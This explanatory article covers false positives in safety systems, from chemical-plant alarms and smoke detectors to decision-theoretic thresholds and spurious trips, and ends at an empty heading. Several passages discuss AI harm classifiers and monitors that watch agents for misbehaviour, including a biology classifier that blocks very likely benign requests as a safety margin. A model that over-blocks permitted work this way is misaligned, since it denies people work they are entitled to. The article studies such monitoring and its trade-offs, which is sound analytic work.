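# False Positives in Safety Systems and Harm Classifiers, and When Operators Switch Them Off

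## What counts as a false alarm, a false stop and a disabled safety system

A safety system monitors an activity for signs of harm and, when it detects them, warns someone or intervenes automatically. Smoke alarms do this in homes, and automatic shutdown valves do it in chemical plants. Harm classifiers are models that do it for AI, triggering a block or a warning when they classify a request, an output or an action as harmful. All such systems sometimes react to something harmless, which is called a false positive. A single false positive seldom matters much, but after a long run of them, the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the protected activity, can learn to ignore the system or switch it off. The system then no longer protects against the real hazard.

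The same event can count as a correct alarm for the device and a miss for the plant, as it did at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in January 2010. A rupture disc, a plate designed to burst under excess pressure, gave way on a reactor containing methyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas. The gas ran into a vent line and out through a small drain hole into a part of the building where few people worked. The disc's alarm went off as intended, but nobody acted on it. Five days later, a gas detector meant for a different chemical picked up the leak, by which time about 2,000 pounds (900 kg) had escaped. The US Chemical Safety Board found that after a history of false alarms, the operators had come to see this one as a nuisance they could safely ignore (CSB, 2011). A bulletin for plant staff from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) adds that the plant had since upgraded the faulty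 device, but the operators did not know.

### The four outcomes of a check

Every check has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the event was harmful and whether the system reacted. The table shows all four for an invented case. An AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful actions and stops 0.4% of the harmless ones.

| | System stops the action | System lets it pass |
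|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | Correct stop: 90 | Miss: 10 |
| Harmless (999,900) | False stop: about 4,000 | Correct pass: about 995,900 |

Where the system only sounds an alarm, "false alarm" replaces "false stop" and the arithmetic stays the same.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that the system flags or stops, here 0.4%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful events that get through, here 10 in 100. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor other models for misbehaviour, uses both measures and calls the false-positive rate the false alarm rate. To judge whether a particular stop is justified, an operator needs a third measure, the predictive value or precision, which is the share of stops that are correct. Here it is 90 out of roughly 4,090, or about 2%.

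By ordinary standards this is not a bad classifier. Its false-positive rate matches the one in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which the AI company measured on 10,000 real actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. The predictive value is low because of the base rate, the share of harmful events among all events checked, which in the table is 1 in 10,000. Harmless actions are so numerous that a tiny fraction of them outnumbers nearly all the harmful ones. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-positive rate:

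predictive value = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

Catching all 100 harmful actions would raise the share of stops that are correct only from 2.2% to 2.4%. For half of the stops to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless actions. If 1% of actions were harmful, about 69% of the classifier's stops would be correct at its original error rates.

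The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector by its error rates while ignoring how rare the hazard is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can recognise an unethical action before it happens, guards against this by computing precision at a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative only if its miss rate is at most 25% and its precision is at least 70%. At the 8% base rate, a monitor that misses a quarter of the harmful cases can meet both thresholds while flagging nearly 3% of the harmless ones. At the rate in the table above, 1 harmful action in 10,000, fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the same monitor's flags would be correct. The 8% figure is a rate of malicious requests from users, used as a proxy for the unknown rate of misbehaviour by models.

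Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system reacts. A stricter threshold catches more harmful events but also stops more harmless ones, so the right setting depends on how serious each kind of error is. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe a simple monitor that reads a safety score after each step of a language model's answer and raises an alarm the first time the score drops below the threshold. To set the threshold, they take a batch of answers already labelled safe or unsafe, choose an acceptable false-positive rate, and pick the strictest value that keeps the share of safe answers flagged within that limit, after a small correction for sample size. The limit then holds on average for new answers, provided these resemble the labelled batch.

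Changing the threshold cannot make up for a poor score. Schirmer and colleagues tested a monitor on maths problems solved by a small model, with the accepted false-positive rate near 30%. The monitor caught over 90% of wrong solutions when a purpose-built checking model supplied the score, but around half when the score was the small model's own confidence in its words.

They call the choice of a threshold "calibration". The word more often means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the requests that a calibrated classifier scores as 30% likely to be harmful are in fact harmful. A classifier can be well calibrated in this sense and still have a badly chosen threshold, so the two need separate words.

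### Faults, nuisances and unwelcome detections

False alarms have different causes and need different fixes. At DuPont, a faulty sensor had often signalled that a disc had burst when it was intact. AIChE groups this fault with alarm limits set too close to normal operating conditions, because both make it hard for operators to tell a real deviation from noise.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, draw finer distinctions for the systems that shut down industrial equipment automatically. A component can activate because of an internal failure. It can also respond to a false sign of danger, as when reflected sunlight triggers a flame detector, or correctly detect a real flame that comes from a welder's torch. Any of these can, but need not, lead to a spurious trip, which is an automatic shutdown when no hazard is present. They use separate terms for the false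 activation of one component, the false activation of a whole safety function, and the process shutdown that may follow.

A smoke alarm set off by cooking is a nuisance alarm, meaning that the device works as designed but there is no fire for the occupant to deal with. In the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's door-to-door *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), 42% of households with smoke alarms said that one had gone off without a fire in the past 12 months. Of those, 77% blamed cooking. Only 3% of households reported an accidental fire over the same period. Replacing the sensor with another of the same type would not help much, but moving the alarm might, because 53% of the smoke alarms nearest the kitchen were within ten feet of the stovetop, closer than the recommended distance. The American fire-alarm code has a wider term, "unwanted alarm",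 for any alarm that does not result from a potentially hazardous condition. SecurityInfoWatch's *Playing Hide and Seek with NFPA 72 Definitions* lists the code's four types as malicious, nuisance, unintentional and unknown.

A detection that follows the system's own rules but still seems unnecessary to the operator is harder to classify. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, because the model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the classifier caught some requests that were clearly harmful and others that were "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge could serve a treatment or a weapon. It also caught requests that were very likely benign, which the company chose to block as a safety margin.

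Anthropic counts blocks in the safety margin as false positives but treats dual-use requests as properly in scope, though a vaccine researcher whose request is blocked may well see no difference. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a clear mistake from June 2026, when a writer for the newsletter typed "What is protein?" and was downgraded to a weaker model. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content and retrained the classifier on them, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its own tests. Dual-use research stayed blocked, so the vaccine researcher could still have the same complaint.

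Engineers can use a second gauge to settle whether a vessel exceeded its pressure limit. But people judge whether a request is harmful by comparing its words with a written policy, and competent people applying the same policy can disagree, with no instrument to settle the matter.

### Per action, per session, per hour, per alarm

A false-positive rate of 0.4% per action and one of 10% per session can describe the same system. If false stops occur independently at 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of containing at least one. With 100 checked actions the chance is 33%, and with 500 it is 87%. If false stops cluster on certain kinds of task, as seems likely, fewer sessions will contain any, but those that do will contain several.

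Schirmer and colleagues count by the whole answer, treating it as flagged if any step crosses the threshold. For answers of 20 independent steps, a 10% rate per answer is about 0.5% per step. The choice of unit also affects how to read Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objects that 5% is comfortable for question and answer but means something else for an agent that works alone for eight hours. The figure also includes correct triggers, so it is not a false-positive rate.

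Plant engineers usually count spurious trips by time. The spurious trip rate in Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas is the expected number of trips per hour or per year. It doesn't use a count of harmless events, because a pressure sensor measures continuously and any division of an hour into "checks" would be arbitrary. It is easier to convert a rate per action into a rate per hour than the reverse. At 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 100 harmless checked actions an hour is falsely stopped every two and a half hours on average, and one that takes 1,000 is falsely stopped every fifteen minutes.

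Figures on disabling have the same problem with denominators. NFPA, the US fire-safety association, found missing or disconnected batteries in 46% of the smoke alarms that were present but did not operate in home fires reported from 2009 to 2013. Nuisance alarms were the leading reason for disconnection. The share of all households that disconnect an alarm could be far smaller, since the 46% counts only alarms that failed in a fire. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses several denominators. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have at least once used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, even if that was months ago. At one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block by the automatic classifier. That could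 reflect useful work or friction, depending on how many of the blocks were mistaken.

### What a false stop costs and how operators respond

The least disruptive intervention is a warning, which takes a moment of the operator's attention. A request for approval is more disruptive because work pauses until a person answers.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of those requests with a block and a retry. When the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. The agent stops and hands over to a human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If no human is available, the process ends. Anthropic says this design makes false positives "survivable", since a mistaken block usually leads to one retry and the session continues.

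Fable 5 sends a flagged request to a less capable fallback model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless they switch back. So one false positive can also send later questions to the weaker model, even if no classifier would have flagged them.

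A full halt has the most serious consequences. In a plant, it interrupts production, puts extra stress on equipment and requires a restart, which carries its own risks. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a false activation can itself create a hazard, as when an airbag inflates while the car is moving.

Operators' responses also vary in severity. The mildest is delay, when someone who expects a false alarm finishes another job before looking. The next is ignoring the alarm altogether, as happened at DuPont. This is possible only where the system relies on a person to act. An operator facing an automatic stop has to do something more deliberate, such as bypassing it for one job or one session. A more severe response is permanent disabling, which includes removing a battery or setting a standing rule that exempts most activity, such as one that lets a coding agent run any Python command without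 asking. Such a rule leaves the safety system switched on but checking very little. The most extreme response is to leave for another product.

Households in the CPSC survey fell at several points on this scale. Most of those whose carbon monoxide alarm had sounded in the past year could not remember what they did. Among the rest, ten ventilated the home, eight removed the battery, six reset the alarm, six called the fire department, five unplugged or disconnected the alarm and three left the house. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, so the people who removed the battery had little way of knowing that the alarm was false. Households also disconnect alarms for reasons other than false positives. Of twelve that had disconnected a smoke alarm, four called it a nuisance and five said it no longer worked.

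An operator's options depend on who controls the switch. A householder can silence a smoke alarm in seconds. A user of Fable 5 can turn off the automatic change to a weaker model, but the classifier keeps running, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. The user can reword the request, accept the weaker model's answer or go to a competitor. A user who leaves drops out of Anthropic's false-positive statistics.

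## How decision theory weighs a false stop against a missed hazard

Suppose a safety system estimates that an event is harmful with probability p. If the event is harmless, stopping it wastes an amount C_false. If it is harmful, letting it through costs C_miss. The expected cost of stopping is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of letting the event pass is p × C_miss. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

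p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

C_false is how much worse it is to stop a harmless event than to let it pass, and C_miss is how much worse it is to miss a harmful event than to stop it. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the rule for classifiers and notes that costs can also be non-monetary, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as the analyst measures them all from the same baseline.

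If a false stop costs a plant $2,000 in lost production and a missed hazard costs $2,000,000, stopping is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 2,000 / 2,002,000, or about 0.1%. At that probability, there are about 1,000 false stops for each correct one, and averting the one accident saves about as much as all the false stops cost. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet applies the same arithmetic to Aesop's boy who cried wolf, where up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one attack if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm.

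Over a whole year, the share of stops that are false is usually lower than at the threshold, because some events score well above it. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, a study of weather warnings, Roulston and Smith (2004) put the cost of a false alarm at $60, for an hour of six villagers' time, and the cost of a missed wolf at $600, for three sheep. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. About 90% of his warnings would be false if his estimates were always just above 10%, but only 45% would be if they were spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

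The right threshold also depends on the stakes of each event. In an example of Elkan's, a bank earns 2% on a legitimate card purchase, loses $20 by annoying an honest customer, gains $20 by catching a fraud and loses the full amount of any fraud it approves. It should therefore refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, but the threshold for a $10,000 purchase is about 2%, so refusing a large purchase can be rational even when it is probably legitimate.

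### From a score to a threshold

Many detectors supply a score instead of a probability, such as a gas concentration or a number from a classifier. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals, handles this by asking how often each kind of event produces a given score. The likelihood ratio is the frequency of that score among harmful events divided by its frequency among harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an event is harmful equal the likelihood ratio times b / (1 − b), where b is the base rate. Stopping pays when those odds exceed C_false / C_miss, which gives

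likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (C_false / C_miss)

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). For the AI agent in the earlier table, with 1 harmful action in 10,000, the plant's costs give a required likelihood ratio of about 10. The classifier should therefore stop an action if its score is at least ten times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. If 1 action in 100 were harmful, the required ratio would fall to about 0.1, and the classifier should stop even some actions whose scores were more common among harmless actions than harmful ones.

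A classifier that does report a probability may have the wrong base rate built into it. If its developers trained it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, an output of 99% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. Where 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the true probability is then about 1%. Elkan's formula for this correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful actions has changed, and that harmful and harmless actions each look the way they did in training.

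Moving the threshold from one extreme to the other traces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, which plots the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-positive rate. At one end the system stops nothing, and at the other it stops everything. The curve climbs steeply at first, because the highest scores come mostly from harmful events, and then flattens. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so the cheapest setting is where the slope equals the right-hand side of the formula. For the AI agent, that slope is about 10. Raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point adds 10,000 false stops, at a cost of $20 million, so it is worthwhile only if it also raises the detection rate by at least ten points, which means catching at least ten more harmful actions.

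Swets and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with mammograms. In their example, lowering the threshold for further tests from a 5% to a 2% probability of cancer raises the detection rate from 80% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 20% to 50%. Among 1,000 women, 50 of them with cancer, the change would find seven or eight more cancers and give 285 more women a false alarm. That is 38 more false alarms for each extra cancer found, so the change is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm.

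A more accurate detector catches more hazards at any given false-positive rate. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which six general radiologists read 118 mammograms unaided, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false-positive rate of 20%, their detection rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept detection at 67% and cut the false-positive rate to 8%. The better choice depends on how much harm false alarms and missed hazards cause, and on whether people keep responding to the detector.

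### Rare hazards and operators who stop listening

The classifier in the earlier table made about 4,000 false stops and 90 correct ones. At the plant's prices, the false stops cost $8 million and the correct ones averted $180 million in losses. By the cost rule, the classifier is well worth running even though 98% of its stops are false. This calculation assumes that the operator leaves it on.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that because intrusions are rare, an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms. The paper's example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers log about 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 harmless event in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000,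 there are 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of alarms are correct. Missing 30% of intrusions at the lower false-positive rate would reduce the share of correct alarms only to 58%. Several detectors in published tests had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to the target.

Staff could in theory investigate every alarm at a site this small, but Axelsson argued that they would soon learn not to bother. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff that could support this claim. Studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson left it to future work to determine how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, and under what circumstances.

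Waiting before acting on an alarm can partly solve the base-rate problem without a better detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a single alarm at Axelsson's site is correct about 1.4% of the time. If a second, independent alarm follows about the same activity, the probability of an intrusion rises to about 91%. In practice, false alarms with a common cause tend to repeat, so the second alarm often raises the probability by less than this, and a real intruder can do damage in the meantime.

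Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, point out that most collision warnings in cars will be false because collisions are so rare, and that drivers dislike false warnings. Their argument favours setting a target for the predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct. A designer would first decide how high that share must be for drivers to respond, then calculate the highest false-positive rate that meets the target. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the situations a system checks would end in a collision, and the system detects 95% of these. For one warning in five to be correct, it can flag no more than about 1 in 26,000 harmless situations.

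According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high detection rate and left the false-positive rate out of the contract. Officials were left asking whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 was true. At one point the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they were distracting pilots and air traffic controllers.

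The cost rule and the predictive-value target can lead to opposite decisions about the same device. The FAA once considered a detector for plastic explosives in luggage that would catch 95% of bombs and flag 5% of harmless bags. Bombs are so rare that the estimate was 5 million false alarms for each true one. If each search costs $10, finding one bomb would cost $50 million, which could well be less than the cost of losing a full airliner, so the detector might be worth using under the cost rule. But a screener who had never seen a true alarm might not search the next bag very carefully.

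### Protection when operators can switch the system off

A simple model brings the operator's reaction into the calculation:

protection = detection rate × share of time the system stays enabled

A setting that catches 99% of hazards while on, but stays on only 70% of the time, catches 69% of them overall. One that catches 90% and stays on 98% of the time catches 88%. If both were always on, the more sensitive setting would miss 10 hazards in 1,000 and the other would miss 100. When the time spent switched off is included, they miss 307 and 118. The more sensitive setting would have to stay on about 89% of the time to match the other.

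The model assumes that hazards are equally likely whether the system is on or off. That is optimistic if operators disable it during the most dangerous work, such as a start-up or a rushed repair. If half of all hazards fell in the 30% of the time when the sensitive system was off, it would protect against just under half of all hazards. For an alarm that relies on a person to act, the model uses the share of true alarms that get a response instead of the share of time the system is on.

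Roulston and Smith modeled weather warnings on the assumption that more people comply when forecasters wait for a higher probability before warning, because a smaller share of those warnings are false. In one case, acting costs 1% of the potential loss, so the standard rule is to warn at a probability of 1%. At that threshold, only about 40% of people comply. If forecasters wait for a probability of 30%, about 79% comply, and total expected costs fall by more than half.

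Raising the threshold helps less when the public is very intolerant of false alarms. Such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are seldom available for rare events, so the higher threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5%. It also helps less when acting is expensive. If acting costs half the potential loss, the standard threshold is already high and needs little correction.

All these results depend on the curve that links false stops to operators disabling or ignoring the system. That curve has to come from evidence about how operators behave, because it cannot be derived from decision theory. Roulston and Smith chose theirs for convenience and call the real relationship "poorly understood". They add that it may depend on what the neighbours do and on how many recent warnings were false, in which case the best threshold would change over time. The 70% and 98% in the example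 above are also invented.

That evidence will not give one curve for all systems. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, Mackie (2023) says that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. Mackie also says that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with a high proportion of false alarms.

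More false alarms can come with better performance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested student pilots with a traffic alert that gave four false alerts for every miss. The pilots complied with it less than with an alert that gave as many false alerts as misses, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at a simultaneous flying task. However, about half of the aircraft they saw were on a conflict course, so even the alert with more false alarms was right about 72% of the time. Applying the result to a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 events would be risky.

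### Who pays, and who decides

The cost rule assumes that one party bears both C_false and C_miss. Usually the operator pays for a false stop, while a missed hazard can also kill neighbours or customers. If the plant's owner would bear only 1% of the cost of the $2,000,000 accident, the owner's threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 9%. The company that supplied the shutdown system might face the whole accident claim but lose only $20 in goodwill from each false stop, which would put its threshold at 0.001%. Both could apply the rule correctly and still set thresholds that differ by a factor of about 9,000. AI companies and their users are in a similar position. A biologist loses an afternoon when a model blocks a harmless request, but the victims of a biological weapon might never have used the model.

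The usual reply is to add up the harm to everyone, including outsiders, and give whoever controls the switch a reason to care about the total. Swets and colleagues note that a single aircraft circling a busy airport after a wind-shear alarm can strain air traffic control for hours, a harm that a narrow count would leave out. Incentives can change behaviour in either direction. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) gives the example of baggage screeners, who may flag more bags if their employer punishes every missed weapon, but fewer because weapons are so rare.

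Minimising total losses can still be unfair to the neighbours, who gain little from the production that a lax setting saves. A regulator can first cap the risk to outsiders, then let the operator minimise losses within that limit. It also helps to state how much worse a miss is taken to be than a false alarm. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that in health care it is often unclear whether a threshold reflects the values of the people affected, and that decision makers may be unable or reluctant to state this ratio, or unaware of it. Anyone who knows the threshold can calculate the ratio. For example, acting at a 5% probability implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

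The rule needs only the ratio of the harm from a missed hazard to the harm from a false stop, which partly answers another objection, that nobody can put a price on a catastrophe. Swets and colleagues also describe a way to avoid stating this ratio by first fixing an acceptable false-positive rate, as Schirmer and colleagues did for their monitor. Whoever sets that limit is still making a value judgement about how many misses to accept.

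The difficulty is greatest for extreme losses. As C_miss grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero and the rule recommends stopping everything. Anthropic moved in that direction when it decided to block nearly all biology queries at the release of Fable 5. But if a miss is so terrible that false stops hardly matter by comparison, the goal is to maximise protection, which doesn't depend on the size of either loss. In the example above, the setting that catches 90% of hazards and stays on 98% of the time is better whether an accident costs $2 million or $2 billion. Even an extreme loss from a miss therefore doesn't justify a setting that operators will switch off.

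This reasoning could reward operators for disabling a system, because those who dislike interruptions learn that designers will relax it in response. Lowering the detection rate is only one way designers can increase the share of time a system stays enabled. Locks, logs of every bypass and better explanations of false stops may also help. If a lock kept the 99% setting on for 95% of the time, the system would protect against 94% of hazards, more than the less sensitive setting does. Someone would still bear the burden of all the false stops, and customers who are free to choose another product could still switch.

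The setting operators prefer may not be the best one, even for the operators themselves. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users often cannot identify the optimal setting, in part because the necessary information is hard to collect. Roulston and Smith would rather have forecasters publish probabilities and let each user decide when to act. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports that earlier studies found such probabilities can improve people's decisions, though not to the best level possible. Publishing probabilities is an option only where a person has time to read them and choose, so someone still has to set the threshold for an automatic shutdown in advance.

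## How industrial engineers calculate and limit false trips

Chemical plants use safety instrumented functions to shut equipment down automatically under conditions that design engineers set in advance. Each function consists of one or more sensors, a logic solver (a computer that compares the readings with a limit) and a final element, usually a valve, that acts on the process. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a line with three pressure transmitters, one logic solver and two shutdown valves. If the pressure reaches 48 bar, at least two transmitters, the logic solver and at least one valve have to work for the line to shut down.

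IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these systems in the process industries, requires a written specification before design begins. The first edition (IEC 2003) required the specification to include a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate," realistic repair times, and rules for clearing bypasses. According to Ye, the 2017 edition requires a maximum rate for each safety function. The standard gives no number, and Lundteigen and Rausand point out that it doesn't explain how the trip rate should influence the design. Ye adds that engineers often ignore the requirement because they are preoccupied with whether the function will work in an emergency.

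Each plant has to choose its own maximum false trip rate for each safety function, based on what a shutdown costs and how many functions could cause one. Suppose a plant has 100 safety functions and its managers will accept one false shutdown every two years. Each function can then trip falsely at most 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years.

### Voting between sensors

A sensor can fail dangerously, by not responding to a real hazard, or spuriously, by signaling a hazard when there is none. Adding a second sensor reduces one type of failure but worsens the other. In one-out-of-two voting (1oo2), either sensor can trip the process alone, which protects well against dangerous failures but doubles the rate of false trips. In two-out-of-two voting (2oo2), both sensors must agree, so false trips become rare, but a dangerous failure of either sensor disables the safety function.

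Engineers call a safety function's miss rate its probability of failure on demand. The simplified formulas below follow Ye. λD is one sensor's rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, λS is its rate of spurious failures, T is the time between tests, and R is the repair time. Times are in years and rates are per year.

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips per year |
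|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λD·T / 2 | λS |
| 1oo2 | (λD·T)² / 3 | 2λS |
| 2oo2 | λD·T | 2λS²·R |
| 2oo3 | (λD·T)² | 6λS²·R |

With a single sensor, a dangerous failure stays hidden for half the test interval on average, so the average probability of failure on demand is λD·T / 2. A 2oo2 system trips falsely only if the second sensor fails spuriously while technicians are still repairing the first, which seldom happens because repairs are short.

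Suppose each sensor has 0.02 dangerous and 0.02 spurious failures a year, technicians test it once a year, and a repair takes 8 hours, or about 0.0009 years. If the sensors failed independently, 2oo3 voting would produce one false trip in about 456,000 years. But real sensors share causes of failure, such as a blocked pipe or a technician who calibrates all three wrongly. Engineers allow for this with a beta factor, β, the share of failures that affect all the sensors at once. These shared failures add β·λD·T / 2 to the failure probability for 1oo2 and 2oo3, and β·λS to the trip rate for 2oo2 and 2oo3. Engineers also multiply each failure rate in the squared terms by 1 − β. The next table compares results for independent sensors and for sensors with a β of 10%.

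| Voting | Failure on demand, independent | Failure on demand, β = 10% | False trips per year, independent | False trips per year, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2oo2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0000007 | 0.0020 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.000002 | 0.0020 |

Common causes now account for 90% of the failure probability under 1oo2, 76% under 2oo3, and more than 99.9% of the false trips under 2oo2 and 2oo3. With 2oo3 voting, false trips are ten times rarer than with a single sensor, whereas the calculation that assumed independent failures gave a factor of about 9,000. IEC 61511 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and each level covers a tenfold range of failure probability. Including common causes moves the 1oo2 and 2oo3 sensors from the range for SIL 3 (0.0001 to 0.001) to the range for SIL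 2 (0.001 to 0.01).

The table also shows why 2oo3 can be worth the price of a third sensor. Compared with 1oo2, it cuts false trips by a factor of 20 and raises the failure probability only slightly. In the earlier plant example, a false stop costs $2,000 and a missed hazard costs $2,000,000. Assuming a real hazard arises once in ten years, the expected annual loss is about $4,000 with 2oo2, $2,000 with one sensor, $300 with 1oo2 and $270 with 2oo3. If a false shutdown cost $200,000, which is more realistic for a large unit, the expected annual loss would be about $8,200 with 1oo2 and $670 with 2oo3.

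### What the formulas leave out

Better sensors do little to reduce a safety function's false trips if its other parts often cause them. Lundteigen and Rausand add the trip rates of the sensors, logic solver and valves to get the rate for the whole function. In Ye's example, the three transmitters use 2oo3 voting, but either valve can stop the flow. If each valve also closes spuriously 0.02 times a year, the valves cause 0.04 false trips a year and the transmitters only 0.002.

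The beta factor is uncertain. The table uses 10% for both kinds of failure, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the usual checklist for estimating β may not suit spurious failures, which can have different causes. A stuck actuator, for example, can stop a valve from closing in an emergency but cannot make it close too early.

Voting also does little to prevent false trips when the same false sign of danger reaches every sensor. For example, three flame detectors with the same welder's torch in view will all vote to trip. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore estimate the rate of such events separately and add it to the trip rate, whatever the voting arrangement. The estimate requires knowledge of the site, such as how often people weld there and where the afternoon sun falls.

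Once the plant is running, its staff can compare the calculated rate of false trips with the actual number. If false trips occur independently at a constant rate, as Lundteigen and Rausand assume, their number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. A plant with 100 functions, each with a rate of 0.02 false trips a year, would average two a year and have about a 5% chance of five or more in a given year. A year with five would be a good reason to check the assumptions. The rate for a single function is much harder to check, since the function has an 82% chance of running for ten years without a false trip.

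### How a false trip can cause harm

IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, classes a spurious activation as a "safe failure" because it normally leaves the equipment in a safe state. But a shutdown and restart can damage equipment, because metal contracts as it cools and expands as it reheats, and repeated cycles can crack it. Stopping one piece of equipment can also endanger another. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a valve that closes spuriously on the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that splits a well's output into oil, gas and water. If the inflow continues, the vessel can overfill or its pressure can rise, and another safety function has to act.

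Restarting gives people more chances to make mistakes. Vaudrey and de Salis (2017), in *Functional Safety*, write that industrial accidents happen more often during start-up and shutdown, much as aircraft accidents do during take-off and landing, though they give no rates. Some start-ups also require operators to switch off protection. For example, a trip that stops a pump at low pressure would prevent the pump from starting, so operators have to override it until the pressure builds up. A false trip can therefore leave a plant with less protection while it restarts.

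Vaudrey and de Salis argue that adding safety functions reduces risk only up to a point. Beyond that point, the plant trips more often, maintenance staff fall behind on tests and operators start to bypass functions. Their "fairly typical example" is operators disabling explosion suppressors after spurious activations. Their curve of risk against the number of functions is a sketch without data, so a plant cannot use it to find that point. Ye also warns that a high trip rate undermines trust and can lead to temporary or permanent bypassing. Both papers base these claims on professional experience, and surveys of defeated machine guards are better evidence of how common bypassing is.

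### Bypasses with a time limit

Plants cannot ban bypasses, because technicians need them to test and repair equipment without shutting down the process. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) recommends that oil and gas installations have a written procedure covering when staff may use a bypass, how to set and remove it, and how to verify that it is off. Staff should also log the status of every bypass and pass this on at each shift change, since the next crew might otherwise assume that the protection is working.

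The safety analysis for a plant may also forbid bypasses on some functions or limit how long they last. Hauge and Lundteigen's scheme for collecting data on safety systems records the number of spurious trips and any bypasses that last more than eight hours. When a function depends on a single component and staff find a dangerous fault in it, the IEC standard allows the process to keep running only if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the working function did. If staff do not finish the repair within the time assumed in the reliability calculation, they must take a specified action, such as shutting the process down.

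These limits matter because even a short bypass can outweigh the benefit of redundant sensors. With β at 10%, the 2oo3 arrangement has a failure probability of 0.0013. Bypassing it for 8 hours in a year adds about 0.0009. Bypassing it for a week adds about 0.019, which makes the function less reliable than a single sensor that is never bypassed. A bypass during start-up would reduce protection more, because hazards are more likely then.

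Hauge and Lundteigen also give operators an alternative to bypassing a troublesome function. They list numerous false alarms that stress control-room staff as a possible reason to start a formal modification. Engineers then analyse how the change would affect the system's protection, and an authorised person approves it. An informal bypass may solve the operator's problem faster, but nobody checks what protection the plant has lost.

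### Limits on alarms in control rooms

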